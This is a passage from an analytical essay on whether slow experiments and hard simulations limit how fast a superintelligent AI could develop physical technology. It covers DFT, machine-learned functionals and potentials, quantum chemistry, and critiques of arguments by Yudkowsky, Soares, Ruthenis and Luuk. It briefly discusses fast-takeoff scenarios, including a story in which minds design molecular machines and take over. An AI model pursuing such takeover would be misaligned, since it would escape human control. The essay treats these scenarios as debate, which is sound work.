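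Schuch and Verstraete's proof covers a general method that has to work for every input. To build the hard cases, they added a separately adjustable magnetic field at each site, which ordinary molecules don't have. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) gives a hardness proof for electrons described with a fixed set of mathematical functions, but leaves open whether the functional stays hard to compute for the densities of real ground states. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) notes that worst-case results show that a limit exists but not how far away it is.

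If finding a material's lowest-energy arrangement is hard even for a quantum computer, the material itself presumably takes an extremely long time to settle into it, as glass does. A designer would have little use for such an arrangement, since nobody could make it.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, drew a much broader conclusion from computational chemistry. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes his argument at length. Naam noted that chemistry is still hard to simulate, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, because the work grows with the square of the system's size even for the fastest methods. He suggested that designing minds might be similar, with a mind of intelligence I taking I² units of work to design. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent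 as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70 per cent of 2.

This figure assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can design only a mind of intelligence 1, although the team in the example has just designed one of intelligence 2. A follow-up post by Naam corrects this with a reader's calculation. Under the same I² rule, an AI of intelligence I designs a successor of intelligence 2√I, which gives 2, 2.83, 3.36, towards a limit of 4. Intelligence still levels off, but at four times the team's level instead of declining. Both versions keep the amount of computing fixed, and nobody has measured whether designing minds follows the same rule as simulating molecules.

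Gwern replies that proofs about worst cases constrain real agents very little. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every list of cities, but programmers have solved one case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. People also use methods that usually work, write programs for one kind of input, or buy more computers. They can change the problem too, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor so that the robots do not need to see as well as people do.

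Gwern is right that the hardness proofs can't support Naam's conclusion, but the route example makes chemistry look easier than it is. A programmer can calculate a minimum length that no route could beat, so she knows how far her route could be from the best. DFT gives an energy with no such limit on its error, so a chemist has to check it against a better calculation or an experiment. Extra computing also helps some methods much more than others. With a thousand times the power, a chemist can handle ten times as many electrons in simple DFT but only 2.7 times as many in standard coupled cluster.

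Changing the problem is the more useful advice for an AI that wants to build something. If its estimate of a bond's strength could be off by 5 per cent, it can design a machine that pulls 10 per cent harder than the estimate requires. It can also choose materials that it can simulate accurately with little computation. It has less choice when the useful property comes from the electrons that are hard to simulate, as in many catalysts with several metal atoms.

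### Learned functionals

Machine learning might improve on these methods, but two common doubts are that it needs a great deal of data and that a model trained on DFT results will reproduce DFT's errors. Skala, a model that Luise and colleagues developed at Microsoft, replaces the approximate exchange-correlation part of DFT. They avoided reproducing DFT's errors by training it on more accurate data: about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from methods as accurate as coupled cluster. These methods are practical here because the molecules are small.

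On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems, Skala had an average weighted error of 2.8 kcal/mol. The best hybrid functional in the comparison had an error of 3.2, and r²SCAN, a functional that needs less computation, had an error of 7.3. On a graphics processor, Skala took at most 30 per cent longer than r²SCAN, while the hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala. These timings cover only the exchange-correlation step and the related exchange calculation, not the whole run. Machine learning has therefore made DFT more accurate as well as faster, at least for molecules made of the lighter and more common elements.

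It hasn't removed the need for experiments even there. On one widely used set of reaction barriers, Skala's average error was 1.75 kcal/mol, enough to change a predicted reaction speed at room temperature by a factor of about 19. Three of the four hybrids in the comparison did better. On a test of the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its average error was 0.92 kcal/mol on 183 ordinary cases and 1.23 on all 200. That implies an average of about 4.6 on the other 17, whose electrons are harder to describe and for which Skala had no training data.

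Training on more data of the right kind improved Skala. When Luise and colleagues trained it only on molecules at rest and on reaction paths, it predicted the shapes of molecules no better than much older functionals. After they added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, it matched or beat the best hybrid functionals. For metals such as iron, a small amount of training data made it about as good as established functionals. Luise and colleagues expect more difficulty with strongly correlated systems, in which the electrons' positions depend heavily on one another, because nobody can yet produce accurate training data for these systems in large amounts. Programmers have also extended Skala to liquids and solids. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) describes this work for CP2K, a widely used program.

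### Learned potentials

A learned potential is a surrogate model that uses the positions of the atoms to predict the energy and the force on each atom that DFT would calculate, without modelling the electrons. Most such models include only interactions between atoms within a set distance of each other, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about ten times as much computing, compared with 1,000 times as much for simple DFT.

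Producing the training data takes a lot of computing. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations covering 83 elements and structures of up to 350 atoms. It took 6.6 billion core-hours, which would keep a single processor core busy for about 750,000 years. Meta ran nearly all of it on servers that would otherwise have been idle. The corresponding collection for solids, OMat24, has about 118 million calculations, according to *Zatom-2* (2026). Once somebody has produced the data, though, anyone can train models on them, and an AI could start from the finished models.

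*UMA* (2025) describes a family of models trained partly on OMol25. When Levine and colleagues tested a medium-sized UMA model on molecules unlike those in its training data, its typical error was about 1.4 kcal/mol. It ranked the different shapes of a flexible molecule to within 0.1 kcal/mol. But it was off by about 3 kcal/mol when an electron was added or removed, and by nearly 8 for the difference between two magnetic states of a metal compound. Larger models cut the second kind of error by only about a quarter, and Levine and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not be enough.

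Many of the models also did poorly on forces between molecules far apart, because they ignore atoms beyond about 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres). A newer small UMA model reduced this serious error from 4.5 to 0.7 kcal/mol. More training data also helped, but one model's error on unfamiliar molecules fell by only about a third with more than 25 times as many examples.

All these errors are measured relative to DFT, so learned potentials may still inherit DFT's own errors. Levine and colleagues generated their data with the hybrid functional that came closest to Skala on GMTKN55, where that functional was off by 3.2 kcal/mol. A potential that reproduced the functional perfectly would have the same error. Luise and colleagues suggest using better functionals such as Skala to produce the training data for the next generation of potentials.

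### Simulated time

Atoms move so quickly that a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, and each step depends on the one before. A microsecond of simulated time takes a billion steps. At a minute per step, DFT would need 1,900 years, while a learned potential that took a millisecond per step would need 12 days.

But a turbine bar has to survive 1,000 hours, which is 3.6 × 10²¹ femtoseconds. A computer that completed a billion one-femtosecond steps every second would take more than 100,000 years to simulate its atoms for that long. More processors can simulate a bigger piece of metal, but the steps still have to run in order. So simulations have their own test latency, which for slow processes can be far longer than the real test's. Engineers avoid this delay by using coarser models of how grains deform and cracks spread, but they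 need furnace tests to set the constants in those models.

### What a rough simulation can save

An engineer can avoid most tests by using a simulation to choose what to test, even if the simulation isn't accurate enough to replace a test. Suppose, as before, that one alloy recipe in a hundred meets her specification. She has a fast program that passes 90 per cent of the good recipes and 5 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 recipes, it passes 90 good ones and 495 bad ones, so about 15 per cent of the recipes that pass are good. If she tests only those, she needs 18 furnace tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding a good one, compared with 299 if she picks recipes at random.

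Chemists mostly use density functional theory (DFT) to screen candidates. They run a crude calculation on thousands, run a better one on the survivors, and make only the last few. Luise and colleagues say that too many candidates still reach the laboratory and fail there, so better functionals should reduce the number of tests further, though the remaining furnace tests would still take six weeks.

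### Learning from measurements

Measurements can sometimes replace computing. In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that a program trained on measurements of some quantum systems in a family can efficiently predict average properties of the others. The theorem applies when the systems are in the same phase, as different samples of a magnet might be, and each system's lowest energy is clearly below its next lowest. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no program can match this guarantee without such data. A later version of the theorem requires less data, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the system's size.

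The theorem supports both sides of the argument. Data from experiments can make a hard calculation easy, so an AI with a century of published measurements can do more than the worst-case results suggest. But somebody has to make those measurements, and the guarantee doesn't cover a phase of matter that nobody has measured.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in quantum states, so it can represent many electrons without an exponentially long list. The favourite test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists model only its most important electrons, for example 54 electrons in 54 orbitals (the regions they can occupy). Those electrons can be arranged in about 4 × 10³⁰ ways.

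In August 2025, *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) predicted that this model would remain beyond the most powerful conventional computers for "many, many years". In January 2026, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reported that a conventional computer had successfully simulated a larger standard model, with 76 orbitals. But in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026), calculations with another conventional method did not converge to chemical accuracy for FeMoco or three other difficult molecules. So when experts call a molecule out of reach, they may only mean that the algorithms they have tried cannot simulate it.

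Estimates of the resources needed on quantum computers have fallen even faster. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reports that an early method for the 54-orbital model needed about 10¹⁵ of the most resource-intensive kind of operation. Later methods need 3.4 × 10⁸, about three million times fewer. They use 1,137 error-free "logical" qubits. Because real qubits make errors, this requires about 500,000 physical qubits, plus more to produce the resource-intensive operations. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) estimates 440,000 physical qubits for a large FeMoco model. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 6,808 for the 54-orbital model, with a running time of 23.6 hours. It assumes cat qubits, a design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error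 in the hardware itself.

These estimates are for machines that nobody has built, so an AI would need new hardware first. The 23.6-hour run would also compute only one energy. To understand how a catalyst works, a chemist needs the energies of many intermediate stages, and computing a hundred of them would occupy one machine for over three months. The 54-orbital model also leaves out most of the cluster's electrons and the protein around it. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* mentions models with 404 orbitals and suggests that a useful quantum advantage for realistic chemistry may be further off than people expected.

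### The actual sample

Even a perfect solver can calculate the properties only of the arrangement of atoms it is given. Physicists usually calculate the band gap of silicon for a flawless, infinite crystal, but a real piece of silicon has impurities, missing atoms, a surface and a temperature above absolute zero. Replacing one silicon atom in five million with phosphorus makes the crystal conduct electricity roughly a million times better, so a chip designer can't calculate how well her wafer conducts unless she knows how much phosphorus is in it. She can't derive that amount from the laws of physics, because it depends on what happened in the factory.

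Listing the positions of the roughly 10,000 phosphorus atoms in a cubic micrometre of that silicon would take around 240,000 bits, but for most purposes their average number is enough, and a few measurements of each batch can supply it. Chip makers also purify their silicon until it is close to the ideal crystal, which makes the calculation fit the material. But they learned to do this through long experience with real furnaces, and a new material would need its own version of that work.

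Turbine bars are harder to describe. Two bars with the same recipe can have metal grains of different sizes because one cooled faster than the other, and grain size affects how much a bar stretches. To predict the stretch, the engineer would have to simulate the casting as well, or cut up a bar and look at its grains.

Single molecules avoid much of this trouble, since two molecules with the same atoms in the same places are identical and have no impurities, but their surroundings still vary. A chemist can calculate how a drug binds to one protein in clean water, but inside a patient's cell the drug is among thousands of other proteins, in amounts that differ between people and that nobody has measured for that patient.

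## Arguments that better reasoning replaces experiments

An engineer who can't simulate her turbine bar may not have to test it either, if old measurements already answer her question. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* collects the main arguments of this kind. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't produce technology a thousand times faster, because those minds would still have to wait for results. But they argue that thinking can shorten the wait, and list six ways.

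### Six ways to need fewer or quicker tests

The simplest way to replace an experiment with reasoning is to find the answer in existing data. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described sluggish blood and constricted vessels in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and relaxes the vessels. Almost nobody had read both sets of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without running any experiment, and a clinical trial three years later found that it helped some patients. Doctors still needed the trial, because none of the papers contained measurements of Raynaud's patients taking fish oil. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of AI that learns to control robots in simulation, which works because physicists measured long ago how solid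 objects move.

A designer can also look for a quicker test that gives nearly the same answer. To find out whether a chemical causes cancer, toxicologists feed it to rats for two years. In the 1970s the biochemist Bruce Ames showed that they could instead put it on a dish of bacteria and count the mutations two days later. This works because many chemicals that cause cancer do so by damaging DNA. But the bacteria don't react to asbestos, which causes cancer in other ways. A quick test can replace a slow one only if both depend on the same mechanism, and Ames needed the results of many slow tests to find out how often his test gave the same answer.

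Many cheap, unreliable tests run at the same time can replace a few good ones. A DNA sequencing machine reads a few hundred letters at a time and makes mistakes, so laboratories read each stretch several times and compare the results. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that the finished sequence had fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, but also nearly 400 gaps where the DNA has unusual structures that the machines couldn't read reliably. More readings on the same machines would not have closed the gaps, because every reading would have failed for the same reason.

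Sometimes one test can answer several questions. In 2020 many laboratories mixed swabs from different people and tested the mixture for Covid-19. If 1 per cent of 1,000 people are infected and a laboratory tests them in 100 groups of ten, about ten groups come back positive. Retesting everyone in those groups brings the total to about 196 tests, instead of 1,000. But if 30 per cent are infected, nearly every group is positive and the method takes about 1,072 tests, more than testing everyone separately. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to run complicated combined tests, because it could easily separate the results. However, analysis can't always separate them. If a chemist puts ten drugs in one dish of cells and two of them cancel each other out, she sees no effect from either, however long she studies the data.

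An AI could also build faster instruments. Drug companies already have robots that test 100,000 compounds a day on proteins or cells. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and imagine an AI ordering a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug the AI wants to try, and perhaps one that takes instructions by radio. Developing that bacterium would itself take experiments. And better instruments speed up making and measuring things but not the process under study, so a tumour in a mouse would take just as long to shrink.

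Finally, a designer who doesn't know which theory is right can build something that works under all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. But according to the American Institute of Physics's *Article spotlight* (2026), the first satellite, launched in 1977, had a switch that turned a correction for relativity on and off. Physicists had calculated that a clock in orbit would gain 445 parts in a trillion, or about 38 microseconds a day. Kaiser (2026) says in *Secret Clocks* that ignoring relativity would make GPS positions drift by more than 11 kilometres a day. But some people doubted that the effect was real. According to *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, the operators left the correction off for about 20 days, measured a gain of 442.5 parts in a trillion, and then turned it on.

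The switch let them launch before settling the argument, but they still had to run the test. It also covered only two possibilities. Some people were unsure whether the clock would gain or lose time, and if it had lost time, neither position would have been right. This approach gets harder as the number of unknowns grows, since a device with ten yes-or-no unknowns has to work in up to 1,024 cases.

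Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people already test less when testing costs more. Software engineers try things constantly because a trial is almost free, while the designers of a space probe think for years and launch once. So the number of tests an industry runs today isn't the minimum it needs. But engineers also test a probe on the ground before launch, and they build it largely from parts that have flown before.

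### *That Alien Message*

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. After about six weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. Nothing more arrives for ten years. They work out that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid supports this theory, and they guess at the laws of the objects' motion. They revise those laws heavily after the third grid, learn little from the fourth, and find the fifth almost exactly as they expected.

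Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames are enough to show acceleration, because the apple moves further between the second and third than between the first and second. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame that showed how a blade of grass bends.

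He accepts that each bit of data can rule out only so much, but argues that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. This method would take infinite computing power, so it may show that data contain more than people get out of them, but not how much of that a real machine could get.

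The story isn't evidence, since Yudkowsky decided what the message would contain and that people could decode it. The humans in it never work out the aliens' physics completely from the pictures. They eventually get access to the aliens' internet, read a handful of physics papers, and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. Then they design molecular machines and take over. The story therefore fits a weaker claim better, that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from experiments others have already run. That claim is also more relevant to a real AI, which would start with the whole human literature.

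### What three frames can show

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied to the apple claim in 2023. He agreed that a few frames would teach an AI a lot. It could notice that some patches of colour move together, infer that they belong to a solid object in three dimensions, and see that the object accelerates. But each further frame would add less. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on, he noted, records no more useful information than a toy one.

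titotal's main objection is that the frames don't favour gravity over other explanations. The room might be in a spaceship that is speeding up, or the floor might pull on things with a constant force. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, so two apples falling side by side should also drift together. But two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times smaller because he forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect his argument.) A light breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. An AI that saw only the video would therefore have some reason to think that masses don't attract each other.

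Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the frames under Einstein / probability of the frames under Newton).

For an apple falling off a table, the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. The fraction is therefore 1, so the video doesn't change the odds, and any preference for relativity has to come from what the AI already believed.

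Yudkowsky's defenders can accept this. A mind that knew curved geometry as well as we know arithmetic might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's, and would then keep both on its list of possible explanations. Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration, not that it would rank first. But the list would also include the spaceship, the pulling floor and countless others, and an AI trying to build something would have to know which was right. titotal ended by jokingly pointing out that both of his own pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

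*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simpler example. If a woman tells you only that she has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. You might find it in her family photographs, but that would be more data. The essay also argues that a superintelligence that knows nothing is impossible, because intelligence consists largely of having useful knowledge to apply. An AI with a built-in tendency to think of relativity would already have part of the answer, and that part has to come from somewhere. This is a good objection to the webcam story, but it is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because a real AI would get its prior knowledge from humans.

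### Einstein before the eclipse

Einstein is the best real example of someone who needed few new experiments. Kaiser explains that Einstein and his colleagues derived the effects of motion and gravity on clocks from general principles rather than from observations. Physicists found the first good evidence for his 1905 prediction that moving clocks run slow in 1938, 33 years later. They waited about half a century for a widely accepted measurement of gravity's effect on the wavelength of light.

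Einstein's general relativity also explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit as soon as he finished it in November 1915. The orbit's long axis turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. A 1913 version of the theory gave 18 arcseconds, and the final version gave 43. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy since 1859, so Einstein could choose between the two versions without a new observation.

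Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that careful thinkers didn't need the 1919 eclipse, when two British teams measured how far the Sun bends starlight, to accept general relativity. That conclusion is probably right, but some of their details are wrong. The theory waited three and a half years for this test, not eight as they say, unless one counts from a 1911 paper in which Einstein predicted only half the right amount of bending. The results also matched the theory less precisely than Yudkowsky and Soares say. The theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds, and the main results were 1.98 and 1.61, the second with a margin of error of about 0.3.

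Einstein needed few new tests because earlier scientists had run so many. The Mercury figure came from generations of telescope observations. He also relied on a century of experiments on electricity and light, and on precise measurements showing that different materials fall at the same rate.

The same kind of reasoning has also failed. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred the existence of an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he predicted. In 1859 he explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet near the Sun that became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier was equally careful both times, and only telescope observations could show which prediction was right.

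Relativity also shows how much tests can speed up. Astronomers argued into the 1930s about whether gravity shifts the wavelength of sunlight. In 1959–60, two Harvard physicists settled the matter in a 22-metre tower, using a nuclear effect that other physicists had just discovered. Yudkowsky and Soares say anyone with space flight could test the theory with satellite clocks in less than a day. That is plausible, given the size of the effect, but rockets and atomic clocks took decades of experiments to develop.

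### The genome and the Higgs boson

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people removing bottlenecks. They say it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. NHGRI likewise puts the cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars and the time saved at two and a half years, but it has also said that precise accounting was difficult and that $3 billion is close to the true cost. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most of the mapping happened in the final two years. But a draft already covered 90 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before the end. Only about a quarter of that draft was in finished form, so the last years mostly added accuracy.

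The Human Genome Project took about a sixth less time than planned, but most of that saving did not come from doing fewer experiments. Laboratories still had to read every stretch of DNA several times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives part of the credit to faster and cheaper sequencing. More money also helped, with yearly US funding rising from $86.7 million in 1990 to $434.3 million in 2002, by Oak Ridge's figures. Reasoning did replace some laboratory work at Celera, a private competitor, which skipped much of the mapping stage by using computers to piece together random fragments of DNA. The finished sequence has also saved later researchers many experiments, because they can look up a gene instead of hunting for it.

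Luuk uses the Higgs boson to show that even a correct theory has to wait for confirmation, but it is closer to a case where thought couldn't replace the experiment. The 1964 theory predicted the particle but not its mass. By 2011 physicists had narrowed the range to roughly 120 to 170 times the mass of a proton, partly by measuring other particles, so reasoning from old data did shrink the search. But they needed the Large Hadron Collider to find the actual value, about 133 proton masses. The collider makes one Higgs boson in every few billion collisions, and the discovery took hundreds of trillions of collisions. A cleverer physicist might have needed somewhat fewer, but not a handful. Many physicists also expected the collider to find the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry, a theory they had found about as convincing as the Higgs theory, but it hasn't found any.

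### Learning without practice

In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that people confuse running trials to learn how some part of the world works with running them to practise acting in it. He thinks a good enough reasoner could skip the practice, because someone who fully understands an environment and a goal can derive the rules of thumb for achieving that goal there. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good opening move without playing a game. Ruthenis concludes that a superintelligence could succeed at something new, even nanotechnology, on its first attempt.

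The obvious objection is that the rules aren't given in advance in engineering. People run experiments largely because they don't yet know how the material, the cell or the machine behaves. When readers pressed him on this, Ruthenis agreed that an AI would still have to gather information. He replied that it wouldn't have to build full-size rockets, because it could learn the relevant physics from smaller experiments that needn't involve rockets. That is a sensible answer, but the AI would still need to run experiments, even if they were cheaper.

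Knowing the rules may not be enough either. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can derive the best move from them. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became stronger than any human knowing only the rules, but it played 44 million games against itself to get there. This partly supports Ruthenis, since the program needed no outside experience. It could practise so much because a simulated game of chess is exactly like a real one and takes very little time, whereas simulating an alloy is slow and only approximates the real material.

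Another objection is that people can measure physical quantities only to a limited precision. Ruthenis replied that if a design needs more precision than that, trial and error can't make it work either. But trial and error often can, because the trials supply information that people couldn't have calculated in advance. A piano tuner, for example, doesn't know the tension of a string or the exact stiffness of the steel, but she can tighten the string and listen until the note is right.

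### How far substitution goes

Reasoning can replace most tests of a whole device when people know the physics, can solve the equations, and have measured the materials. The Manhattan Project, for example, designed two kinds of atomic bomb and exploded only one of them as a test before using both. Its scientists didn't test the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima because it worked by firing one piece of uranium into another, and they were confident in their calculations. They also had very little uranium to spare. The plutonium bomb depended on explosives squeezing a ball of metal evenly from all sides, which they could not calculate with the same confidence, so they tested it in the desert first. Even the uranium bomb needed many smaller experiments, on how uranium absorbs neutrons and on the gun that fired it.

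Interpolation, or estimating a case that lies among others people have measured, can also replace many tests. DeepMind trained another of its programs, AlphaFold, on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over half a century. It can now predict the shapes of many other proteins in minutes, often about as accurately as an experiment that would have taken months, though it does worse on proteins with few known relatives. Similarly, if others have tested alloys close to the turbine engineer's, she may need only one or two tests to confirm a prediction, but she can't be sure that nothing unusual happens between two recipes that behave well.

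Reasoning can suggest which test to run in conditions that nobody has explored, but it often can't predict the result. Around 1900, physicists disagreed about what would happen to a metal's electrical resistance near absolute zero. Some expected it to fall steadily to nothing, some expected it to level off, and Lord Kelvin thought it would rise without limit. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and its resistance suddenly vanished. An AI that had designed a device to work under all three theories would not have allowed for this sudden drop. It could have discovered the drop with a single experiment, as the laboratory did, but only with liquid helium, which Onnes had spent years learning to make.

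## Models of takeoff when every test takes time

Suppose a team is developing a battery in ten design-build-test cycles. In each cycle the engineers think for one week and test for three, and they can't plan the next design until they have the result. The project takes 40 weeks. An AI could shorten it in several ways:

| Change | Cycles | Thinking per cycle | Testing per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
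| None | 10 | 1 week | 3 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Instant thinking | 10 | none | 3 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Fewer cycles as well | 3 | none | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Shorter tests as well | 3 | none | 3 days | 9 days |

The total time is the number of sequential cycles multiplied by the time each one takes. Once thinking is instant, only the number of sequential tests and the length of each test matter. Suppose instead that the engineers still think for a week in each cycle but need only three cycles, with three-day tests. They finish in 30 days, while an AI that thinks instantly but runs the original tests needs 30 weeks.

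### Speeding up only the thinking

Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, applied this kind of arithmetic to whole fields of science. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, sorts what holds research back into deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulation. He expects AI to help mainly with intelligence and routine labour. He then uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

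1 / (1 − f + f/S).

The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large S becomes. Duraisamy guesses that AI could speed up 90 per cent of the work in pure mathematics, which gives a limit of 10. For commercial aviation he guesses 30 per cent, because people still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. That gives a limit of about 1.4.

In the battery project, thinking takes 10 of the 40 weeks, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1.33 times (40 weeks divided by 30). But the project took only 9 weeks when the AI needed fewer cycles. Amdahl's law doesn't allow for this because it treats testing as a fixed amount of work. Better thinking can reduce the testing needed, which can save more time than the thinking itself took.

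Duraisamy says that his percentages are illustrative, that the bottlenecks affect one another, and that AI might produce tools that ease the physical ones. He still rules out a tenfold speed-up in aviation under any circumstances, but that conclusion holds only if the other 70 per cent of the work stays as it is.

### Luuk's model

Luuk does let intelligence reduce the number of tests. In his model an agent makes progress by picking hypotheses and testing them, and a number b between 0 and 1 represents its skill. With probability b it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick turns out to be productive with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

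b + (1 − b)r.

Every test takes the same time whoever runs it, so the ratio of two agents' speeds equals the ratio of their chances of picking a productive test. If a superintelligent agent has b = 0.9, an ordinary one has b = 0.1, and one random pick in ten is productive, their chances are 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, respectively. The superintelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast.

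The stronger agent's advantage depends on how rare good hypotheses are. If every hypothesis is productive, the two agents are equally fast. If half are, the stronger agent is 1.7 times as fast, and if one in a hundred is, it is 8.3 times as fast. As r approaches zero, random picks stop helping either agent and the ratio of their speeds approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9. In general, the upper limit of this ratio is the stronger agent's b divided by the weaker agent's.

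Luuk checked this with a simulation. Each agent has 100 real hypotheses to test, which stand for possible improvements, and in most scenarios also some duds that never help. Whether a real hypothesis helps depends partly on which others the agent has already adopted, much as a new fuel may be useful only in a new engine. The agent can't test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others. It tests one hypothesis at a time, and Luuk records how long it takes to make all the improvements it can find. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones.

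He ran six scenarios 100 times each at five levels of skill, or 3,000 runs in all. Two of the scenarios add delays for getting permission. These are the average times in the other four, including those of an "oracle" with b = 1:

| Scenario | Ordinary (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent (b = 0.9) | Oracle (b = 1) | Speed-up, ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
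| 70% known, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| 10% known, nine duds, digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| 10% known, nine duds, physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |

All the speed-ups stay below the ceiling of 9. Luuk emphasises that even the oracle needs 902 units in the physical scenario, against 9.4 in the digital one. But he had set the physical tests to take 100 times as long, so a result about 96 times as long is hardly a surprise. (The physical scenario also has more interactions between hypotheses.)

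The 902 units amount to about nine tests, which is a more informative figure. Nine tests in a row would take 27 days if each took three days, or just over a year if each took 1,000 hours, like the turbine test. Luuk notes that a larger set of hypotheses would lengthen every agent's time without changing the ceiling on the speed-up, so the model can't show how many tests a real technology would need.

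### The dilemma

Luuk argues that a fast takeoff needs both a large advantage for the superintelligent agent and a short total time, and that a large advantage doesn't guarantee a short time. Adding duds to the first scenario raised the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent got slower. The superintelligent agent's own time hardly changed, going from 12.2 units to 13.1. On this argument, superintelligence adds little when good hypotheses are easy to find, and when they are hard to find it adds a lot but still has to wait for each test in physical engineering.

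This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that an AI a thousand times better than us would finish a thousand times sooner. It's less of a problem for someone who argues from the total time the AI would need, because an AI that needs twelve one-day tests finishes in twelve days, whether humans would have needed 22 tests or 2,000.

Luuk's model assumes that thinking takes no time for any agent, so it leaves out the advantage of thinking faster. Even if humans needed only 22 tests, they might not soon reach the same result without the AI. If they spent a month planning each one-day test, the 22 tests would take nearly two years.

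### How good is the ordinary agent?

The ceiling of 9 assumes that an ordinary agent has b = 0.1, a value Luuk chose rather than measured. He also tried weaker agents. The superintelligent agent's ceiling is 100 against an agent with b = 0.009 and 1,000 against one with b = 0.0009. The actual speed-ups in the physical scenario were 55 and 82, respectively. The ceiling grows without limit as the weaker agent's b approaches zero.

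Of the two metallurgists looking for a turbine alloy, the first picks recipes at random and succeeds once in a hundred tries, so her b is 0 and r is 0.01. The second succeeds once in five tries, which requires a b of only about 0.19. He is far less skilled than Luuk's superintelligent agent, yet he is 20 times as fast as the first, and the formula sets no ceiling on his advantage because her b is 0.

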